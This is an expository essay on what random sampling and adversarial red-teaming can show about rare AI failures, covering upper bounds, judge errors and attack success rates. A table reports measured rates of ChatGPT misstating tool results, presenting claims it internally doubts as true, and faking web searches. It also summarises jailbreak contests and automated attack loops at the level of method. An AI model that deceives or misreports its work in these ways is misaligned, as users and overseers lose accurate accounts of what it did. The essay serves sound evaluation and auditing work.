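# Random sampling and adversarial search as evidence about rare AI failures

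## How often a system fails and whether it can be made to fail

Developers and outside auditors test AI systems to learn whether and how often the systems fail. A failure here is an output or action that violates a criterion the tester set before testing. A specified judge, who may be a person or another AI model, decides whether each output or action is a failure.

Testers can look for failures in two broad ways. They can take a random sample, picking cases by chance from a defined population (all of last month's conversations, say) so that each case has a known probability of selection. Or they can run an adversarial search, choosing cases that seem likely to make the system fail. The searchers can be human experts, other AI models, or optimisation programs that alter a prompt bit by bit. When they act as attackers, the search is usually called red-teaming, a term AI testers borrowed from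 cybersecurity. Red-teaming can only look for ways in which a model is unsafe, but CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that people often take a plan to red-team a model for safety as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards.

### Ordinary use, existence and attack

Test results can provide evidence about three easily confused things: how often a failure occurs in ordinary use, whether any input causes it, and how often it occurs when some users are attackers.

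The failure rate in ordinary use is the probability that a single use ends in failure, under a stated distribution of uses. If customers start asking about lost passwords instead of late parcels, the failure rate can change even though the model hasn't. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate is never a property of the model alone. It also depends on how the evaluator drew out the harm, which threat they assumed, how they picked the cases, and which scoring rule they used, since a stricter judge gets a higher rate from the same model.

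Whether a system can be made to fail seems to be a yes-or-no question. One reproduced failure shows that it can, but no number of clean tests shows that it cannot, because there are always inputs nobody tried. CSET makes this point about red-teaming. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) makes it too, and adds that testers who look for difficult cases cannot use the results to draw conclusions about average performance.

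A language model picks each piece of text from a probability distribution, and almost any continuation has some tiny probability, so an input that can produce the failure almost always exists. It is more useful to ask whether some input produces the failure with a probability high enough to matter, and whether anyone could find that input with realistic effort.

The failure rate under attack depends on how many of the users are attackers and how good they are. If a share *a* of all uses are attacks, then

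overall failure rate = (1 − *a*) × (rate in ordinary use) + *a* × (rate among attacks).

Rare attacks can cause far more failures than ordinary use, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose ordinary users meet the failure once in ten million uses, one use in 10,000 is an attack, and one attack in ten works. Attacks then cause one failure per 100,000 uses, about a hundred times as many as ordinary users do. The assumed success rate is not unreasonably high. *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2025) puts the chance that sophisticated attackers break a model's safeguards at roughly 50% when they get ten attempts.

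The share of attacks is much harder to estimate. Kaur compared two public sets of adversarial test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. So the test sets do not represent ordinary traffic. They may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against. The share can also change overnight, because an attacker who finds a working prompt can post it online.

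An auditor may care about all three quantities. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list intentional misuse and unintended system behaviour as separate categories of risk and want auditors to cover both.

### Which input arrives, and which output the model draws

Each time someone uses a language model, the output depends on chance in two ways. The input is unpredictable, because nobody knows what the next user will type. The model also samples its output from many possible ones, so the same question sent twice may get different answers.

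The chance that one fixed input produces the failure when the system answers it once is the elicitation probability of that input. The failure rate combines the two sources of chance: for every possible input, multiply the probability that it arrives by its elicitation probability, then add up the products. In symbols, with *P(x)* for the probability that input *x* arrives and *e(x)* for its elicitation probability,

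failure rate = Σ *P(x)* × *e(x)*, summed over all inputs *x*.

Two systems can have the same failure rate but differ in how easily an attacker can make them fail. One system might fail every time on one input in a million and never on the rest, while another fails once in a million answers whatever the input. A random sample of ordinary uses cannot distinguish them, because both have a failure rate of one in a million. An attacker who finds the bad input can make the first system fail every time. The second system has no such input, so the attacker would have to query it about a million times on average to get one failure.

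Most safety tests focus on inputs and take only one or a few answers to each. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied the range of outputs a model gives to the same input. They gave five openly available models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no trick wording to get around the safety training. They first recorded one answer to each request, generated by always choosing the most probable next piece of text, and then drew 10,000 answers to each at random from the model's own probabilities. A judge model scored every answer for harmfulness. The table gives the reported share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

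| Model | Single most probable answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, most of the requests that looked safe on one answer had a small but nonzero elicitation probability. These are small models, and the percentages may not hold for the largest commercial ones. Errors by the judge may also have inflated the percentages. If it wrongly labeled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of the requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. The low count for Olmo-3-7B is some evidence against this, since a judge that erred that often on every model would have raised that count too.

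Angell and colleagues chose the requests because they were harmful, so the percentages also do not measure the other source of chance, which is how often real users send similar requests.

### Rare failures at large volume

A small failure rate matters more when the system has many users. The expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of uses, so a one-in-a-million failure happens about 1,000 times in a billion uses. Angell and colleagues point out that people query language models billions of times a day, so a failure that no tester has seen could happen every day.

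An expected number of failures is an average, so it can mislead when it is small. At a rate of one in a million, a million uses give one failure on average, but the chance of at least one is only about 63%, because some batches of a million contain two or three failures and others contain none. A footnote in the paper by Angell and colleagues treats the expected number and this probability as the same, but they are close only when the expected number is well below one. Over a billion uses, at least one failure is almost certain, so the distinction no longer matters.

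Tail risk is the part of expected harm that comes from rare and severe failures, and it can outweigh everything else. In an invented example, a clumsy answer happens once in 1,000 conversations and costs $1 to put right, while a serious breach happens once in a million conversations and costs $100,000. On average, clumsy answers cost a tenth of a cent per conversation and breaches cost ten cents. The breach is a thousand times rarer but accounts for about 99% of the expected harm. A tester who reads 1,000 conversations will probably see a clumsy answer but almost certainly won't see a breach.

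If a single occurrence of a harm would be a catastrophe, the chance of it ever happening is more useful to know than the expected number of occurrences per year.

### What an audit opinion is

An audit opinion is an auditor's formal conclusion on a stated claim, with a stated level of assurance. The practice comes from financial accounting, where the claim is usually that a company's accounts give a fair picture. The International Federation of Accountants' (IFAC) *International Standard on Auditing 200* requires the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning no error big enough to sway the people who rely on them. Reasonable assurance is high but falls short of certainty. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2026), the latest revision of the standard by the Irish regulator IAASA, keeps that definition.

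An auditor tests only part of the records because examining all of them would take too long and cost too much for the opinion to be useful. IFAC acknowledges this and tells auditors to put most of their effort where they expect errors and to use testing to examine the rest. There is always some risk that the procedures will miss a material error, which accountants call detection risk.

The sampling terms come from a companion standard, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022). The population is the whole set of data that the auditor samples and wants to draw a conclusion about. Sampling risk is the risk that the auditor's conclusion from the sample differs from the one they would have reached by applying the same procedure to the whole population. Non-sampling risk is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any other reason, such as examining an error and failing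 to recognise it.

Both risks carry over to AI. A company could have a second AI model read every conversation its assistant has, which would eliminate sampling risk for those conversations. Non-sampling risk would remain, since the second model can miss failures. A larger difference from accounting is that financial auditors examine a year that is over, while people who rely on an AI system mostly want to know about future conversations, including some with future attackers.

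Frontier AI auditing is a young field. As Brundage and colleagues define it, third parties with deep access to non-public information rigorously verify the leading developers' claims about safety and security, and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. They propose four levels of assurance and judge that the top two are not yet feasible. Demand for audits already exceeds what the methods can deliver. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside assessors. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that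 it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative much beyond the specific settings tested.

### An invented example: the support assistant

In an invented example that also appears in later sections, a company runs an AI support assistant that handles 1,000,000 conversations a day. The failure of interest is disclosing another customer's data. At a failure rate of one in a million, this would happen about once a day.

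An auditor draws a random sample of 3,000 conversations from ordinary use and finds none in which the assistant discloses another customer's data. The auditor also commissions four independent search campaigns, each with ten hours of expert time and no shared notes. Three campaigns find nothing, but in the other, an expert finds a prompt that makes the assistant disclose another customer's data. The expert sends the prompt in 100 fresh conversations, and the assistant discloses data in 30 of them.

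These results have three different denominators. None of 3,000 conversations failed, one of four campaigns succeeded, and one prompt worked in 30 of 100 repeats. The 30 in 100 estimates the elicitation probability of a single input, not how often customers type that input. The auditor also cannot split the campaigns into individual prompts to get a larger number of trials. Kaur insists that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last answer, has run only one trial.

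The random sample suggested that the assistant was reliable, and the adversarial search found a prompt that makes it fail. These results are consistent. Suppose this prompt, or an equivalent one, causes the failure 30% of the time and nothing else causes it. The failure rate in ordinary conversations then depends on how often such prompts appear.

| How often the prompt turns up | Expected disclosures per day | Chance that 3,000 random conversations show none |
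|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 10 million conversations | 0.03 (about one a month) | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 41% |
| 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 0.01% |

A clean sample would be a real surprise only in the bottom row. The auditor would very probably have found no leaks in 3,000 conversations whether the assistant leaked about once a month or thirty times a day, and the same prompt would have worked in either case. These rates are for ordinary use. Someone who knows the prompt and uses it gets another customer's data in about three tries out of ten, whichever row is true.

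## What a random sample shows about a rare failure

The support assistant's auditor found no disclosures in 3,000 random conversations. Many failure rates could produce that result, but the auditor can calculate which rates are too high to be plausible.

### The upper bound after a clean sample

Suppose the assistant discloses data in a share *p* of its conversations. One randomly drawn conversation is then clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent ones are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which it reaches 5%:

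(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 3,000 conversations, the bound is 0.0998%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty samples of that size would contain no disclosures. At a million conversations a day, the auditor's clean sample is compatible with up to about 1,000 disclosures a day.

The bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Kaur credits the formal version of this approximation to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 operations without a given complication. At 30 operations, it gives 10% where the exact bound is 9.5%, so it is slightly cautious.

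The table gives the number of clean conversations needed to rule out a given failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Needed for 95% confidence | Needed for 99% confidence | Disclosures a day at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 1 |

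Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more conversations, but making the upper bound on the failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

The auditor needs about three million clean conversations to rule out a disclosure rate of one in a million. The assistant produces that many in three days, but reading them at a minute each would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. In practice, another AI model would have to do most of the judging.

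The calculation still works if the sample contains a failure. If one of the 3,000 conversations had contained a disclosure, the best estimate of the rate would be one in 3,000 and the upper bound would rise to about 0.16%. But measuring a rate takes far more data than bounding it. An estimate accurate to within about 20% needs roughly 100 observed failures, so measuring a failure rate of one in a million would take roughly 100 million conversations.

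### Prior beliefs and predictions

Bounds computed this way will be at least as high as the true rate in at least 95% of samples. The calculation doesn't show that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below this particular bound, 0.0998%.

To give a probability for the failure rate itself, the auditor needs a prior, which is a distribution of belief over possible rates before the test. Bayesian statistics then reweights each rate by how probable the observed result would be at that rate. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) derives Bayesian formulas for software that combine random test results with a prior and with information about how likely each input is.

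Sometimes the prior hardly changes the bound. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes tests of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The software was supposed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands (situations that require a safe shutdown), a modest target because the reactor had a separate backup system. The operator had a simulator that could generate realistic demands, and both sides accepted that they could judge each response correctly. For 99% confidence that the software meets the target, the standard method requires 4,603 demands without a failure. A uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, requires 4,602.

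Other results depend much more on the prior. After 3,000 clean conversations, a uniform prior gives an expected rate of one in 3,002, or about 333 disclosures a day. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice for someone who claims no prior knowledge, gives one in 6,002, or about 167 a day. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice when no event has occurred, and recommends a prior based on what the analyst knows.

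The same paper warns that cautious upper bounds can mislead when used in later calculations. Suppose a company compares two assistants, one with no failures in 300 test conversations and the other with none in 3,000. If the company treats the upper bounds as the actual failure rates, the first assistant appears to fail ten times as often, although the only known difference is the number of tests.

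A small sample may barely change an informative prior. An auditor might think it equally likely that the assistant never discloses data and that it does so once in 10,000 conversations. If the second is true, a sample of 3,000 conversations would still be clean 74% of the time, so a clean sample lowers the auditor's belief in it only from 50% to 43%. Nearly all of the conclusion comes from the prior, and the company and its critics would probably choose very different ones, so an auditor who relies on an informative prior has to explain where it came from.

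Littlewood and Wright have a further objection to bounds, which is that users want to know whether the system will work over some future period. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next *m* trials are all clean after *n* clean ones is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

After 4,602 clean demands, this formula gives 99% confidence that the next 46 will be clean and 82% confidence that the next 1,000 will be. For the support assistant, 3,000 clean conversations give 99% confidence in the next 30, which it handles in less than three seconds. The next 3,000 have about a 50% chance of all being clean. These figures are pessimistic if there are good reasons to expect a low failure rate, because the uniform prior gives high rates so much weight, but those reasons have to come from outside the sample.

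### Rates too low to test

Engineers faced this problem decades before chatbots. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that they began working on it because some safety-critical systems needed a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. A single copy would have to run for about 340,000 years, and 10,000 copies in parallel would still need 34 years.

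Their original paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), considers whether other evidence could establish what testing cannot. It covers models of how software improves as developers fix faults, models that calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts, and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these can support stronger claims than testing alone, but the paper concludes that engineers had no way at the time to establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion.

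The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. In the United States, human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A hundred cars averaging 30 miles an hour day and night would take more than 11 years to drive that far. Measuring the fatal-crash rate to within about 20% would take about 10 billion miles, and the company would surely replace the software long before its cars had driven that far.

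Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a computer can run thousands of conversations at once. But test sets are tiny compared with the billions of queries a day in ordinary use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual test set at hundreds to thousands of queries and proposes a way to forecast failures beyond the sample. Without such a forecast, 1,000 random queries without a failure are consistent with up to about three million failures in a billion. Kaur's example of a typical benchmark, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. If none of them produced a failure, that would rule out a failure rate of 1% on prompts like those in the benchmark, but ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take nearly six times as many prompts.

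### When the cases are related

The formula assumes that each trial gives new information. Testers often break this assumption to save effort. They may write 300 prompts and reword each one ten times, or pick 300 customers and read ten conversations from each. If the assistant handles one version of a prompt safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so 3,000 such conversations contain less information than 3,000 unrelated ones.

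Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. For groups of *m* cases each, it is

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. It is 0 if the cases are unrelated and 1 if each group passes or fails as a whole. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 3,000 conversations then count as about 545 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%, or 5,500 disclosures a day. If the correlation is 1, they count as only 300, and the bound is about 1%.

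The auditor can't estimate the correlation ρ from a clean sample, because every outcome in it is the same. The auditor can borrow a value from a more common kind of failure, but it may not carry over. The safe choice is to count groups instead of conversations. This gives a valid bound whatever the correlation is, provided the groups are all the same size and the auditor drew them at random.

An auditor who draws individual conversations at random from last month's records avoids most of this problem. The conversations may resemble one another, but the sampled ones are chosen purely by chance, so the bound holds for last month, though it may not hold for next month. For example, if a faulty software update makes the assistant fail all day, a sample from a month without such a day won't show how often those days occur.

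### Errors by the judge

When a failure is rare, even an accurate judge can raise more false alarms than it finds real failures. Suppose an AI judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations, and the assistant discloses data in one in 100,000 conversations. In a sample of 3,000, the auditor should expect about 3 false alarms and 0.03 real disclosures, so about 99% of the flags would be wrong. Even if the assistant never disclosed anything, the judge would have about a 95% chance of flagging at least one of the 3,000 conversations.

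Here, the judge flags few enough conversations for people to reread them all. In a sample of three million, it would flag about 3,000 by mistake along with 30 real disclosures, and rereading them at a minute each would take about 50 hours.

Subtracting the expected number of false alarms works only if the auditor knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If it were 0.102% instead of 0.1%, the error would be twice the true disclosure rate. Showing that a judge's false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 conversations known to be harmless, with no flags on any of them, which makes checking the judge as hard as checking the assistant.

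Missed failures are harder to deal with because nobody rereads a conversation that the judge passed. If the judge catches only 60% of real disclosures, the auditor has to divide the upper bound by 0.6. For 3,000 conversations with no flags, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.17%. The auditor has to estimate the 60% from a separate test on conversations with known disclosures, and the judge may be worse at spotting kinds of disclosure that the test didn't include.

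### When use changes

The bound applies only to the population that the auditor sampled. Suppose that none of the 3,000 conversations failed, and that 2,700 were about late parcels and 300 about lost passwords, matching the company's traffic. If password questions later grow from a tenth of all conversations to half, the bound no longer applies to the company's traffic.

The auditor has only 300 password conversations, all clean, so the failure rate in password conversations could be as high as 1%. When these conversations made up a tenth of traffic, the overall failure rate could have been as high as about 0.1%. Now that they make up half, it could be as high as about 0.5%, or 5,000 disclosures a day, which is five times as many.

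The auditor can make this correction because the old sample included some password conversations. Miller and colleagues designed their formulas so that testers could update the estimate when they changed their assumptions about the inputs. But reweighting can't help with a kind of use that never appeared in the sample. If the company lets the assistant issue refunds next month, the auditor can't use the old conversations to bound how often refunds go wrong, because none of those conversations included a refund.

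### Failure rates in ChatGPT conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT misbehaves in ordinary use and tested whether they could predict those rates before releasing a model. They took real conversations with an older model, removed its last answer, and had a new model answer instead. An AI judge checked the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same judge checked the new model's answers to real users.

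The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and use through other companies' software, so the rates may not hold in those cases.

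The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4. The researchers fixed the predictions after the model's release but before they looked at the real rates.

| Misbehaviour | Predicted per 100,000 answers | Measured per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting information as true when its reasoning indicates otherwise | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 198.2 | 206.8 |
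| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Some of these failures are common enough for a modest random sample to find, but others are too rare. At the measured rate, about nine in ten random samples of 3,000 answers would contain no unsafe help with self-harm.

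OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical prediction across several models was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on the browser trick, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the real product. For GPT-5.4, their method did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one, but it did better on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

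Errors by the judge could account for some of the measured failures too. Williams and colleagues say that their judges may be imperfect, and the predictions can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes both before and after release. But false alarms must be rare when the measured rate is low. The judge flagged only 3.7 answers per 100,000 for self-harm, whereas a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have produced about 100.

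Changes in use also show up in the data. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also changing the model's instructions during that time. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the replay method on about 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 that are public, so outside auditors can use them too. The old conversations gave a rough guide to failures in ordinary chat. Errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tool use and long tasks, which people rarely asked of chatbots when the data was collected.

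Even 700,000 conversations gave a weaker guarantee about new kinds of misbehaviour than the rule of three would give. With a perfect judge and one kind of failure to look for, a clean sample of that size would give an upper bound of about one in 230,000 on the failure rate. Williams and colleagues could claim to detect only new kinds that occur at least once in about 35,000 answers, because they assumed their search would notice a new kind only after ten examples and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. They also assumed the search never misses a kind with ten or more examples, but their evidence for this comes from only one fairly common behaviour, the browser trick.

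OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It recommends red-teaming and other targeted tests for rarer failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of a million has less than a 10% chance of containing one.

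## What an adversarial search shows, and why it gives no rate

A searcher might find a one-in-ten-million failure in an afternoon, because they don't have to wait for a customer to type the right words. But the searcher doesn't select inputs with known probabilities, which are what let an auditor turn a count of failures into a rate.

### The search loop

In nearly every search, the searcher proposes an input, runs the system on it, scores the output, and uses the score to choose the next input, repeating these steps until they find a failure or use up the budget.

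*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) automates this loop with one AI model that writes the tests and another that judges the tested system's responses. The program counts tests and failures for each of 12 kinds of risk. After a first scan of all 12, it usually draws a random guess at each kind's failure rate from the range that the counts leave plausible. It then tests the kind with the highest guess. This tends to be a kind with many failures, but it is sometimes a kind with few tests, because the plausible range for that kind is so wide.

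Human red teams do this less formally, by following up whatever looked odd in the last answer. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the practice back to a Prussian war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. How a team divides its time affects what it finds. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, compares two teams that each spend 50 hours in total. One has 50 people who each spend an hour trying many kinds of attack, and the other has five experts who each spend ten hours on one kind. The first team covers more kinds of attack, while the second can develop attacks that take many steps.

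Other searches replace the human with a trained model. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train AI models to look for prompts that produce a chosen behaviour. Others use optimisation programs, which make many small changes to a prompt and keep the ones that improve a score, such as the probability that the target model begins to comply.

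### One failure refutes the claim that there are none

Engineers who test automated vehicles and similar machines already separate searching for failures from measuring how likely they are. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) calls the first task falsification and defines it as finding any input that makes the system fail.

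Suppose the company says that its support assistant never discloses another customer's data. One real disclosure refutes this, however strange the prompt and however many clean conversations came before it. How the expert chose the prompt doesn't matter, so the search doesn't have to be random. But the same disclosure would not refute a claim that the assistant does this less than once in a million conversations.

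Before relying on the disclosure, the auditor has to check that the name and address belong to a real customer. The assistant may have invented them, as language models can, so someone should compare the output with the company's customer records.

AI judges often misjudge whether an attack has produced a harmful answer. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four openly available models, kept answers that an AI judge had flagged as harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 as harmful, or about 22%. (The paper prints this share as 78%, which fits neither its counts nor its remark that labels become rarer towards the harmful end of the scale.) On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other AI judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. A search that runs until an AI judge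 flags something will therefore find harmless answers that the judge has mislabelled as well as harmful ones.

The auditor should also send the prompt again in fresh conversations to estimate its elicitation probability. The attempt that uncovered it can't count towards the estimate, because the expert picked out the prompt for having worked. If an expert tries 100 prompts once each, and each has an elicitation probability of 1%, at least one will probably work. Any prompt that does will have succeeded in 100% of its attempts, though its elicitation probability is still 1%.

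A few repeats aren't enough to dismiss a failure. A prompt that causes the failure 1% of the time has about a 90% chance of not causing it in ten repeats, and the auditor would need about 300 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing it again. The support assistant's prompt was much easier to confirm because it worked in 30 of 100 fresh conversations, which puts its elicitation probability above about 22% at 95% confidence.

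Repeating a prompt also lets the auditor show more than that the failure exists. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) distinguishes finding single examples of failure from establishing a pattern of behaviour, which it treats as a statistical hypothesis. For instance, an auditor could test the hypothesis that the expert's prompt works at most 20% of the time. Thirty successes in 100 repeats are strong evidence against that hypothesis, while the first disclosure alone is hardly any. But if the auditor retests hundreds of prompts, some will by chance look worse than they are, so the standard of evidence has to rise with the number of prompts.

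What a failure shows also depends on the setting in which it was found. Zhang and colleagues test AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, but they use simulated tools that never touch real files or mailboxes. A failure in these tests shows that the model attempted something harmful, though a real product might have blocked it. Majumdar and colleagues criticize AI red-teaming for concentrating on models and neglecting the larger systems around them. If the expert attacked a copy of the support assistant without the company's access controls, the disclosure refutes only a claim about that copy.

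Some developers make their tests unrealistic on purpose. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes simulations meant to reveal the most concerning actions a model might attempt, regardless of how likely the opportunity is in real life. Anthropic writes that the failures in another set of experiments "are not real-world incidents" but early warning signs. That seems the right way to report them, because they can refute the claim that a model would never attempt such an action but don't show whether it will ever get the chance.

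### The searcher chose the cases

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a public contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to break rules. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Participants eventually got every model to show every forbidden behaviour, so the share of goals reached was 100%. In a test with a subset of the attacks, a single query was enough for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. None of these figures is the rate at which the models break the same rules for ordinary users, which could be far lower.

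In the sum for the failure rate, Σ *P(x)* × *e(x)*, ordinary users determine how often each input *x* arrives. In a search, the expected share of successful attempts is

Σ *Q(x)* × *e(x)*,

where *Q(x)* is the share of attempts that the searcher spends on input *x*. The elicitation probabilities are the same in both sums, but the searcher picks *Q* to make the total large, and keeps changing it as the search goes on.

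Suppose the expert testing the support assistant sends 50 useless prompts and then the one that works 30% of the time. If she stops at the first disclosure, she will have one success in about 53 attempts, or 2%. If she keeps sending the working prompt until she reaches 500 attempts in total, she will have about 135 successes, or 27%. The assistant, the expert and the risk to an ordinary customer are the same in both cases.

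Zhang and colleagues measured how much the result depends on the searcher. They tested one model, Kimi K2.6, in 49 runs, pairing each of seven AI models as test writer with each of the same seven as judge. The measured failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77%. It averaged 58% when GPT-5.5 wrote the tests and 13% when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did. The choice of test writer accounted for 74% of the variation and the choice of judge for only 6%, although some of the remainder may be chance because each pairing was run only once. When the researchers gave Kimi a fixed set of prompts instead, the rate was between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the judge. They state that their figures describe what the search discovers, not how often failures occur in deployment.

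Some automated methods, such as the one in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), recover the probability of a failure under a stated distribution of prompts, but they work only if we know how the search relates to that distribution. We don't know this for a search by a human expert, because nobody can say how probable it was that the expert would type a particular sentence.

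### When attack success rates can be compared

People use attack success rates to rank systems and attacks, even if these aren't failure rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many of these rankings are unsound. They treat each published rate as an estimate of some underlying probability. For a comparison to be sound, they say, the probabilities must be worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and the rates must measure them accurately ("measurement validity").

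The first condition often fails because researchers count success differently. An attack success rate usually gives the share of goals reached, such as getting a model to explain how to build a phishing website. Some researchers allow one attempt per goal, while others allow many and count the goal as reached if any attempt works. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

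1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The system is exactly as safe as before.

In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new attack reached 89% of its goals on a Llama 2 model and an older attack reached 31%. But the new attack generated 392 answers for each goal and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the older attack generated a single answer after 500 steps of improving the prompt. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per answer would give a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

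They then repeated part of the study with 100 harmful requests, collecting 49 answers to each request under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words. With one answer per request, the success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. With 49 answers, it rose as the settings became more random. Extra randomness had lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others. This barely changed the average, but it allowed repeated attempts to succeed on more requests.

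The spread of success rates across goals matters because it affects how much repeated attempts help. Suppose each of 100 goals has a 1% chance of success per attempt on one system, while on another system one goal always succeeds and the other 99 never do. Both have a one-attempt success rate of 1%. With 100 attempts per goal, the first system's rate rises to 63% and the second's stays at 1%.

The same team also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each, without using any attack. When the model's sampling was set to be very random, at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published attacks on that model had reached 88% with about as many attempts. Different judges scored the two results, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that some elaborate attacks do little better than repeating the request.

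As for the second condition, some test sets include requests that aren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. They found that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Judge errors can even reverse the ranking of two models. In another study, an attack's measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a judge that followed fixed rules, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

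### The case for comparing anyway

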